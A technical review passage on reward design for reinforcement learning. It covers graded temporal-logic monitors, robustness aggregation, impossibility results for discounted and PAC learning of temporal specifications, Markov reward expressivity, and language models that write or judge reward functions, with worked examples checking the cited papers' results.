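Quantitative monitors keep a record of the whole run. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) adds registers, which store numbers, to a finite-state machine. Each basic condition has a value from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agent has covered. A register for "eventually" keeps the highest value so far, and one for "always" keeps the lowest. At each step, the agent receives the formula's current value times a weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, it receives 0 or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, regardless of the other formulas' values. The number of machine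 states grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written reward functions on 12 standard tasks. They scored task completion at the end of each episode and averaged the scores over all of training. The agents never received these scores. The table gives half of the results, in percent.

| Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
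|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

The graded monitors beat the true-or-false ones on 11 tasks, though often narrowly, and the hand-written rewards beat the graded monitors on 9. On Frozen Lake, the graded monitors did worse than the true-or-false ones, which contradicts the paper's summary that they always do at least as well. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in small grid worlds, simple distance measures ignore obstacles and can lead an agent into dead ends.

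The largest gain, on Acrobot, doesn't come from grading alone. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) list the Acrobot formulas in an extended version of the paper. The true-or-false monitor had a weight of 10 on reaching the goal, while the graded one had a weight of 50 and included an additional term for upward speed.

If a register stores the lowest value so far, that value can never rise again during an episode. In one version of the pole-balancing task, the value for balance falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. If the pole tilts halfway to that limit even once, the stored value stays at 0.5 or below for the rest of the episode, however steady the pole is afterwards.

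The printed rules for the registers have a more serious problem with requirements about order. In the errand formula, "eventually (shelf and eventually bay)", the inner register stores whether the cart has been at the bay so far, and the "and" combines this with whether the cart is at the shelf now. A cart that visits the shelf and then the bay gets 0, because it has left the shelf by the time the bay register rises to 1, while a cart that visits them in the wrong order gets 1. This contradicts the paper's theorem that the register always equals the formula's value. The published code may work differently, and the error doesn't affect formulas without such nesting, such as "eventually reach the goal". Anyone who uses these monitors for ordered tasks should first test them on a few short sequences of events, including one in the wrong order.

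The formal definition also gives the agent the machine state but not the registers. The machine moves through its states in a fixed order whatever the agent does, so only the registers contain information about earlier events. Without them, the cart in the corridor again could not tell whether to go to the shelf or the bay. Adding the register values to the agent's state fixes this.

### Reducing masking

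A designer can write a separate formula for each requirement and add up the weighted rewards, as Adalat and Belardinelli do for balance and position. This prevents one formula from masking another but brings back the fixed trade-offs of a weighted sum. The designer can instead rescale the scores before taking the minimum, or replace the minimum.

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch derive reward scores from a hybrid-systems model, which combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with equations for continuous motion. They adapted a formally verified model of a train protection system to a car that has to drive as fast as the speed limits allow. A program turns the model into a formula that checks each acceleration the agent chooses. The formula requires the car to brake before a lower speed limit if it could not otherwise slow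 down in time.

In that situation, the model requires braking at exactly full force. The robustness of an exact equality is 0 when the car meets it and negative when it doesn't, so under a plain minimum, a car that brakes correctly can't score above 0 whatever else it does. Qian and Mitsch therefore leave an equality out of the minimum whenever the car meets it, so that the other requirements determine the score.

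Their rescaling functions change the size of a score but keep its sign. One example cubes all negative scores to penalize violations more heavily. A violation of 2 becomes 8, but a violation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125, so the effect depends on the units. For speed scores, they use the cube root for violations smaller than 1 and the cube for larger ones, which turns 0.5 into 0.79 and 2 into 8. They also recommend adding the safety score to the main reward only when the car violates the model. Otherwise the car could get more reward by staying far inside the safe range than by making progress.

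One configuration rewarded the car for slowing down before a lower speed limit began. The agents converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the environment's standard reward, but Qian and Mitsch trained the two with different learning rates. Some of the agents still exceeded the limit where it dropped. Another configuration deliberately rewarded the car for reaching the current limit by the end of each stretch. With the rescaled speed scores, the agent sped up towards 80 km/h and was then too fast when the 40 km/h stretch began. Rescaling thus strongly affected behaviour, and the agent's safety depended on which requirement the rescaling emphasised.

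Singh and Saha replace the minimum. For n scores ρ₁ to ρₙ, their formula for "and" is

A = (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ × erf(μδ))/n

Here δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, μ is a setting, and erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The formula subtracts a penalty for imbalance from the average score. With μ = 0.3, the scores 1, 1 and 3 combine to 1.26, between the minimum of 1 and the average of 1.67. "Always" applies the same formula over time, while "or" and "eventually" add the penalty term instead of subtracting it. The program computes the reward at every step from the most recent part of the run, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the run to end.

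Singh and Saha acknowledge that the sign of the result no longer shows whether the run satisfies the specification. For example, scores of −0.5, 1 and 1 give 0.26, although the run violates one requirement. They argue that a reward only has to guide learning. Their argument is reasonable for soft requirements, but such a reward lets an agent make up for a safety violation with speed.

The proof that every requirement influences the result applies only when all the scores are equal. With μ = 0.3 and a gap larger than about 1.8, improving the best score lowers the result rather than leaving it unchanged. Raising the 3 in the example to 4, for instance, reduces the result from 1.26 to 1.20.

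The experiments used six simulated robots. The specification for Hopper, for example, required the robot to exceed a speed of 0.5 within 15 steps, and to keep its body above a height of 0.7 and its angle below 1 throughout a 20-step window. Singh and Saha compared their formula with the standard minimum and maximum and with three earlier alternatives, and tested each trained controller on 100 runs. The table gives the average distance covered and the number of runs that met the safety requirements.

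| Robot | Standard: distance | Best earlier alternative: distance | New formula: distance | Standard: safe runs | New formula: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 471.3 | 541.9 | – | – |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 99 | 100 |

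Every robot travelled farthest with the new formula, with almost no loss of safety. The 100 runs measure how reliable a trained controller is, not how much results vary between training runs, which may be a lot. In a separate comparison of training lengths, the half-cheetah covered only 416 with the new formula after the standard amount of training, less than with the best earlier alternative. Its specification has only one requirement, to exceed a low speed within ten steps, so masking between requirements can't explain its result.

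The thresholds in the formulas also need tuning. Singh and Saha tried four thresholds for forward movement in a version of Hopper's specification with shorter windows. The robot covered a distance of 15.9 with a threshold of 0.1 and 20.7 with 0.5. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it covered no distance and failed the safety requirements in all 100 runs. A high threshold may make the reward negative at low speeds, so the robot gains by falling over and ending the episode. This is more likely than Singh and Saha's suggestion that the demand for speed made the robot fall, because a robot that fell while hopping fast would have covered some distance.

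## Specifications that no reward function captures

A program can compile a temporal formula into a reward machine, but an agent that maximises the machine's discounted reward doesn't always maximise its chance of satisfying the formula. This depends mainly on whether the task has a fixed time limit.

### Exact translation with a time limit

A specification is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Deliver the box within 50 steps without touching a shelf" is finitary, with H = 50. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that the all-or-nothing reward, when given at step H, is an exact translation of such a specification.

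This holds for any γ above 0 and any transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know how the environment behaves. But the agent's state must include the number of steps left, because a cart with five steps left may have to risk a shortcut that it should avoid with forty left.

### Why discounting fails without a time limit

"Eventually reach the bay" is not finitary, because a cart that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive on the next one. The cart satisfies the formula no matter when it arrives, but a later arrival earns a smaller discounted reward.

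Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a four-state example that also fits the warehouse. The cart can take a ramp, which brings it to the bay immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps it permanently. Or it can drive one step to a door and wait there, with probability ε of getting through to the bay at each step. A cart that keeps waiting arrives with probability 1, so the door is the better choice under the formula.

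Suppose the cart receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the bay, for ever. The expected returns are

ramp: γ/(2(1 − γ))
door: εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the ramp returns 9.5 and the door about 3.03. The agent therefore learns to take the ramp and fails half the time. The average wait at the door is 100 steps, and discounting shrinks a reward that far away to 0.6% of its value.

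The door has the higher return only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.9901 here. Raising γ to 0.999 gives 499.5 for the ramp and 908 for the door, which ranks them correctly. But if the door opens with probability 0.0005, the ramp has the higher return again. A designer who doesn't know ε can't be sure that any given γ will rank them correctly.

Penalizing the trap corrects the agent's choice in this example, but not in every case. With a penalty of 1 for every step in the trap, the ramp's return at γ = 0.95 falls to 0, so the agent prefers the door. But if the ramp works 99% of the time and the door opens with probability 0.0001, the ramp's return is 18.6 and the door's is 0.04. The agent then prefers the ramp, although only the door is certain to lead to the bay eventually.

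Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no reward can avoid this. Their theorem covers every discount factor below 1 and every reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, if the designer has to choose both without knowing the transition probabilities. In terms of the ramp and the door, the proof goes as follows:

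1. Suppose the ramp always works and the door never opens. A faithful reward must give the ramp a higher return than waiting for ever, by some margin.
2. Let the door open with a tiny probability. The cart will almost certainly still be waiting during the early steps, which make up nearly all of a discounted return, so the return from waiting hardly changes.
3. Let the ramp fail with a tiny probability, small enough to use up only part of the margin.
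4. The ramp still has the higher return, but now only the door leads to the bay with certainty.

The same argument works for "always" formulas.

In extreme cases the reward may be more sensible than the formula, since few people would accept an average wait of 10,000 steps to avoid a 1% risk of failure. But in those cases "eventually" was the wrong specification, and the designer should have stated how long a delivery may take.

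### Why a fixed number of samples is not enough

An algorithm could maximise the probability of success directly, without rewards, but it would face another limit. Some algorithms for discounted rewards are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm can compute in advance how many samples it needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within that tolerance of optimal. The number of samples depends on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

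Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula in linear temporal logic has a probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether it is satisfied. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas.

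In Yang and colleagues' basic example, recast for the warehouse, the cart stands in front of two levers. Each pull of the good lever opens the way to the bay with probability p, and each pull of the bad one drops the cart into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The good lever is on the left in warehouse A and on the right in warehouse B. The transition probabilities in the two warehouses differ by at most p, which could be one in a billion, yet always pulling the left lever is certain to succeed in A and fail in B.

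The proof needs only a few steps. Each pull ends the wait with probability p whichever lever the cart chooses, and the outcome in A is the opposite of the outcome in B. Any policy that keeps pulling levers therefore has success probabilities in A and B that add up to 1, so no policy can be within, say, 0.1 of the best in both. Until a pull has an effect, the samples from A and B look the same, and the algorithm can only guess. In at least one of the warehouses, its guess is wrong at least half the time. The chance that nothing has happened after N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the algorithm fails with a probability of at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ requires

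N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the number of samples needed is about 160 at p = 0.01 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number fixed in advance is always enough.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because rare events hardly affect them. With a single reward of 1 for reaching the bay, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, even the good lever has an expected return of only 0.0001, so choosing the wrong lever lowers the expected return by at most that much.

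Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find a pattern of events that can repeat any number of times while a later event can still change whether the formula is satisfied. They build a version of the lever problem in which the cart goes through this pattern while it waits. They also test existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The smaller p is, the more samples the algorithms need for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

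Checking a finished policy runs into the same difficulty. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study certificates that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1. A certificate assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls, on average, by at least some fixed positive amount at every step outside the goal. Since the numbers can't fall below 0, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Akshay and colleagues prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to find such a certificate or to check a proposed one. If the only way to the goal is a rare transition that hasn't been sampled yet, the data look the same as data from an environment where the goal can't be reached.

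A known lower bound on the transition probabilities makes certification possible. The program estimates a model from samples and uses the expected number of steps to the goal as the certificate, which can be valid despite some error in the estimates. For example, if the program estimates that the door opens with probability 0.012 when the true probability is 0.01, it assigns the waiting cart the number 83. That number still falls by 0.83 per step on average, so the certificate is valid. In the paper's experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the estimates were less accurate than the proof requires.

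### Alternatives and what they assume

The table shows how several objectives rank the ramp and the door when ε = 0.01.

| Objective | Ramp | Door | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.95 | 9.5 | 3.03 | Nothing, but the ranking is wrong |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 | 499.5 | 908 | Knowing that γ is high enough for this environment |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.95 | 10 | 20 | A suitable γ for some other formulas |
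| Discounted "eventually", γ = 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.152 | Accepting that late success counts for less |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | 1 | An algorithm for average rewards |

**A high enough discount factor.** For every formula in linear temporal logic and every finite environment, some discount factor is high enough to make the translation exact. Alur and colleagues describe several methods based on this idea, including one by Bozkurt and colleagues that uses different discount factors in different states. How high the discount factor must be always depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a large default and hope it is enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that guarantees for continuous states and actions, which most robots have, are still an open problem.

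**Eventual discounting**, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, discounts only the steps that bring a positive reward. Waiting at the door then doesn't lower the return, which is exactly proportional to the probability of reaching the bay. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the method as preserving optimal behaviour. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, object that it generally does so only with a suitable γ. One example is the formula "visit the charger again and again, for ever". With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.95, a cart that makes 100 visits and then breaks down earns 99.4% of the maximum, although it violates the formula. Its expected return is higher than that of a cart that keeps visiting for ever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never gets there.

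**Discounted temporal logic** changes the meaning of the formula instead of the reward. In a simple version, reaching the bay at step k satisfies "eventually" to the degree γᵏ. Such formulas translate directly into discounted rewards. Under this meaning the ramp is the better choice, so the method suits designers who will accept more failures in exchange for early success.

**Average reward.** If the reward is 1 for every step after the cart reaches the bay, the long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching it. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually" and, with the rewards reversed, for "always". Average reward fails for "again and again" if the reward machine receives only a list of events. A cart that is certain to return to the charger every 1,000 steps averages 0.001 visits per step. A cart that parks at the charger with probability 0.9 and otherwise never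 reaches it has a higher average, 0.9, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

Le and colleagues solve this with a reward machine that also receives the environment's states and the agent's actions. The machine searches for a loop that would satisfy the formula if the agent stayed on it, and gives a reward of 1 for every step on that loop, however rarely the loop passes the charger. If the agent leaves the loop, the rewards stop until the agent discovers a new transition. This translation is exact for every formula in linear temporal logic, but the machine has to record which transitions the agent has seen, and even 30 possible transitions have about a billion combinations. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the machine can be as small as the automaton for the formula.

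To maximise the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems in which the discount factor γ approaches 1. With probability 1, the policies are all optimal from some point in the series on, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that point.

**Known bounds on probabilities.** Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the cart waits at a door 459 times and the door never opens, either it can't open or an event with a probability below 1% has occurred. With such a bound, PAC algorithms exist even for formulas without a time limit. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that suffice, such as which transitions are possible or how long runs tend to last.

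*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds how far the agent is from optimal after a finite number of episodes. For general formulas, the algorithm must first learn which transitions are possible, and this step also assumes a known minimum transition probability.

When no bound is known, an algorithm can guess one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains in stages. In stage k, it assumes a minimum probability of 1/2ᵏ and uses the same number as its tolerance and its failure probability. If the true minimum is 0.01, the guess is low enough from stage 7 on. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the tolerance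 is smaller than this gap, any such policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail.

The proof allows for an enormous number of simulations. With ten states, five actions, 10% random exploration and a guess of 0.1, it assumes that the agent has only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance per run of seeing the rarest transition. With practical adjustments, though, the algorithm did well on nine standard benchmarks, where its policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the agent found an optimal policy long before it could have shown that the policy was optimal, because its upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16.

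This algorithm stores a model of the environment. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) achieves the same kind of guarantee with one table of values. For 100 squares and five actions, the table has 500 entries, whereas a model can need 50,000. The method assumes that the agent can't stay within any group of states forever, so it doesn't apply to a cart that can always choose to wait.

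### Tasks that need memory

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward, even when the designer knows every transition probability. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs.

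Suppose a cart keeps moving between two rooms and must use a different action in each, with either action allowed in the first room. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each room, so using the same action in both rooms is also optimal, although it isn't acceptable. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has the same problem, but it becomes expressible if the state also records the direction of the last move, because the designer can then penalise every change. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes the result as a limit on rewards that use the same states as the environment.

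This definition is stricter than most designers need, because it requires every acceptable policy to be optimal. A designer who only wants a cart to move in one direction can reward it for moving left. Le and colleagues give an example in which a Markov reward cannot single out even one acceptable policy. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once, but staying at home for ever earns the same average reward as visiting once and then staying at home for ever. A reward machine that counts visits as "none", "one" or "more" can reward the two differently.

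Abel and colleagues also provide a test for whether a suitable Markov reward exists. For each policy, a program calculates how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The requirement that one policy earn more than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in the action taken in a single state. Linear programming then finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

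The test requires the transition probabilities, and a reward that passes in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. When they ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, especially when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. Because these sets were random and not drawn from real tasks, the results are little evidence of how often the problem affects real specifications.

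Using several reward functions at once is more flexible than using one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a collection of Markov rewards that characterises it, but the paper doesn't provide an algorithm for finding that collection.

### Tasks that end within a known time

If every task ends within a known number of steps H, as a delivery with a deadline does, neither impossibility theorem applies. A reward given at step H captures the specification exactly, and PAC algorithms exist. Rare events are less of a problem because they have less time to occur. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring within 50 steps, so an agent that never learns about it loses little.

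The time limit has to come from the real task, because it can change which policy is best. With ε = 0.01, a cart that waits at the door reaches the bay within 50 steps 39% of the time and within 100 steps 63% of the time. The ramp succeeds half the time under either limit. The door becomes the better choice at a limit of 70 steps, so a designer who shortens episodes to 50 steps to speed up training would teach the cart to take the ramp.

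Writing the formula in LTLf, the version of temporal logic for finite runs, does not by itself set a time limit. A finite run may still have no known maximum length, and "eventually" then causes the same difficulties as before.

The reward at step H is still sparse, but under the usual conditions the designer can add potential-based shaping and keep the translation exact.

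## Language models as authors and judges of rewards

Since 2023, researchers have tried giving language models the work of writing the scores, formulas and event detectors that turn a specification into a reward. The model can write a reward function as code, which then runs without the model, or it can act as a judge that returns a score or a preference based on what the agent did. A designer can inspect the code before training starts, but can find a judge's mistakes only in the cases it judges.

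### Drafting, training and revising

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the language model GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without its reward function. The model had to write a reward function in Python. Each search repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent on every candidate that runs, and scores the agents with a fitness function, a fixed measure of success at the task.
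3. For the best candidate, the program lists how the fitness and each reward term changed during training.
4. The model reads this list and writes 16 revisions of the best candidate.

The model wrote 16 candidates in each round. Each search had five rounds and each task had five searches, so the model wrote 400 candidates per task. Writing many at once guards against faulty code, because even if 70% of the candidates crashed, all 16 would crash only about 0.3% of the time. The list of terms is useful because a low fitness score doesn't show which part of the reward went wrong.

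Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but this figure counts ties. In their detailed results, the generated rewards matched or beat the expert ones on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, for a total of 24 of 29. The comparison was also uneven, because the learning algorithm's settings suited the expert rewards, while the search for generated rewards could test hundreds of candidates against the same fitness function used in the final comparison.

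Eureka relies on a person to supply a success measure, which serves as its fitness function, and the language model writes rewards to guide the agent. The search doesn't enforce requirements that this measure omits. For example, a measure that counts only the warehouse cart's deliveries omits the requirement about shelves. The generated rewards also aren't potential-based, so the fitness test is the main safeguard against a reward that teaches the agent the wrong behavior.

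One of the rewards printed in the paper contains a mistake that this test can miss. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so it paid the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision corrected this and added a penalty for letting the object spin faster than 0.5:

penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

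The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the speed rises, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a hand that exceeds the limit is penalized less for exceeding it by more. The code calls this term an "angular velocity penalty", which suggests that it grows with speed. A hand can still reach the target orientation under this reward, so a high fitness score wouldn't reveal the mistake, but calculating the penalty at two speeds does.

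*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitness function with human feedback. GPT-4 writes the reward code from the goal, a compact description of the robot and the objects, and a list of useful functions. A program runs the code and returns any error messages to the model, a step that cut the share of faulty code from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and comments in plain language, without needing to read the code.

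Even without user comments, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Comments helped when the written goal was incomplete. For example, a four-legged robot that had to lie down did so the wrong way up, and the user corrected this by specifying which way its body should face. On a cube-stacking task, comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the first draft of the reward was fairly good.

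Xie and colleagues also describe a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet. The robot could pull the handle or the edge of the door, and the handle is better because it avoids damaging the furniture. Using the handle is a non-functional requirement that the user may not think to write down until they see the robot pull the edge.

### Cheaper searches and smaller pieces

Later systems are designed to reduce the training, code or human help that the loop needs. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Eureka and Text2Reward need extensive search or human feedback because they treat a long task as a single piece, which makes the reward code complicated. Its method splits the task into short subtasks and rewards progress on each.

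*MLREF* (2026) instead splits the reward function into modules, each consisting of a written specification and the code that implements it. The language model can add or delete a module, rewrite both parts, or change only the code. The last operation would suit the faulty spin penalty, which implemented the right intention with the wrong formula.

Training an agent for every draft reward takes a lot of compute. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, each draft first has to run in a sandbox, where it can call only a few harmless functions. An agent then trains on it briefly. If the agent's success rate is below a threshold, the language model receives a diagnosis of the failure and revises the code. Only the last version gets a full training run. This check may reject a good reward if the agent learns slowly at first. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026),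 the CARD system revises its code using feedback on trajectories, without training an agent in every round.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They collect objectives that people may have, identify the ones that can be measured from the agent's observations, and write those as Python functions, which a later stage combines in a weighted sum. They also estimate the lowest and highest total that each function could reach over an episode. These totals are the right basis for setting weights, because a penalty that the agent incurs at every step can add up to far more than its weight suggests, as the parking rover's time penalty did. But the totals are guesses, and the reward will omit any objective that doesn't come up in the conversation.

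Methods that rely on a success measure still need someone to supply it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tries to remove this step with LEARN-Opt, a system that derives its own metrics. This would help with tasks that have no obvious success measure. However, if the language model misreads the task description, the reward and the metrics may contain the same mistake, and a badly trained agent would pass the evaluation. A designer who uses such a system should keep at least one measure that the model didn't write.

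### A potential learned from pairs of pictures

Reward code needs variables such as positions and angles. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can judge camera images instead. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* shows such a model two images from the agent's training, with a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to it. A neural network then learns to give each image a score r that fits the answers. The formula for the probability that the model prefers image 1 is

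exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the scores are 2 and 0, the probability is 0.88. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used r directly as a reward. The newer one, VLM-PBRS, turns it into a potential:

Φ = 0.9/(1 + exp(−r)), or 0 in a terminal state

A score of 0 gives a potential of 0.45, and a score of 2 gives 0.79. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the reward for the last step is 1 minus the previous potential, so it is always at least 0.1.

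Suppose the task is to open a drawer, but the vision-language model wrongly scores pictures of a closed drawer higher than pictures of an open one. An agent that receives r as its reward has a lasting incentive to keep the drawer closed. If r only sets the potential and the shaping conditions hold, the mistake slows learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The potential changes throughout training, so the program recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps after each update. In the experiments, episodes end only at a time limit of 500 or 280 steps. Even if the program left the potential in place at the final step, the leftover term at γ = 0.99 would be at most 0.006 for 500 steps or 0.054 for 280. By comparison, the primary reward is 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position.

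The experiments used two small vision-language models that can run on a single graphics processor. Müller and Kudenko, who developed the method, measured accuracy by comparing the models' answers on 10,000 image pairs per task with the correct answers.

| Task | Correct labels | Learning compared with the primary reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
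| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

The labels for the door and the drawer were no more accurate than always choosing the first image, which would be correct 49.5% of the time. On the last four tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of the comparisons, although each pair appeared in both orders. On the button task, the agent learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with a hand-written dense reward. Adding RL-VLM-F to the same primary reward interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks.

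In another test on the door task, a program replaced the vision-language model and gave correct labels at a chosen rate, with 20 runs per setting. The labels sped up learning when at least 60% of them were correct. When fewer than half were correct, agents tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping. Agents given only wrong labels still learned the task eventually, as the theorem predicts.

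They also ended up ahead of the agents without shaping, which the theorem doesn't predict. The paper suggests the shaping may have made the agents explore more efficiently, even in the wrong direction. If so, some of the improvement on the other tasks may also have come from better exploration rather than the model's judgement. Training agents with a random potential would help separate the two effects.

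### Detectors learned from labelled recordings

Designers usually program a reward machine's labelling function by hand, which is difficult when the agent sees only camera images. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead train event detectors on recordings with labels at every step. A designer can then write any reward machine that uses these events, and the agent trains on the rewards that the machine and the detectors produce. For their grid world, OpenAI's o3 model could also write the machines from plain-language descriptions.

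The same recordings provide a potential. For each event and its opposite, a network estimates how soon the agent could bring it about, as a discounted value. The program takes the minimum of these values for "and" and the maximum for "or". It then calculates, for each transition out of the current machine state,

value of bringing about the event × (reward + γ × value of the next machine state)

The potential is the highest result. In the cart's errand at γ = 0.9, the "Loaded" state has a value of 1 and the pick-up has no reward. When the cart is five steps from the shelf, the value of reaching it is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the potential is 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.59. When the cart is one step away, the potential is 0.9. The potential therefore rises as the cart approaches the shelf, whereas a potential that depends only on the machine state stays the same.

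Taking the minimum can overestimate progress. An agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and to a triangle, but may be far from a red triangle. This error affects only the guidance. A faulty detector is more serious because it changes which runs earn reward, and potential-based shaping then preserves the optimal policies for the wrong task.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with coloured shapes, using 5,000 recordings of random movement. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, using 350 recordings they made by steering the arm themselves. None of the arm recordings involved more than one box. The table gives the average total reward over five training runs, measured with the correct labels.

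| Task | Best recording | No shaping | Potential from machine state only | Full potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in order, repeatedly | 3 | 4.68 | 5.27 | 5.36 |
| Grid: visit all six objects in order of colour | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grid: visit three colours but avoid triangles | 1 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Arm: lift and hold the red box | 736 | 0 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Arm: pick up three boxes in order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
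| Arm: find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

On the grid, a potential based on the machine state was nearly enough. The arm almost never lifts a box by accident, so it needed the full potential to learn anything. It then learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although none of the recordings showed this.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly from the recordings. Agents trained on its predictions solved none of the tasks reliably. With the arm, they earned high predicted rewards but hardly any real ones, a typical sign that an agent is exploiting errors in its reward.

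The labels in these experiments came from a hand-written labelling function. The results therefore show that an agent can train without one if it has a modest number of correctly labelled recordings. People labelling videos of a real robot would make mistakes, and the experiments don't measure how much those mistakes would matter.

### Tests as rewards for code

When the agent is itself a language model, its output is often an entire answer, such as a computer program, and the specification is a written request. For programs, the designer can turn the functional requirements into automatic tests. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) uses the following rewards:

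| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | −1.0 |
| Error while running | −0.6 |
| Program runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Program passes every test | 1.0 |

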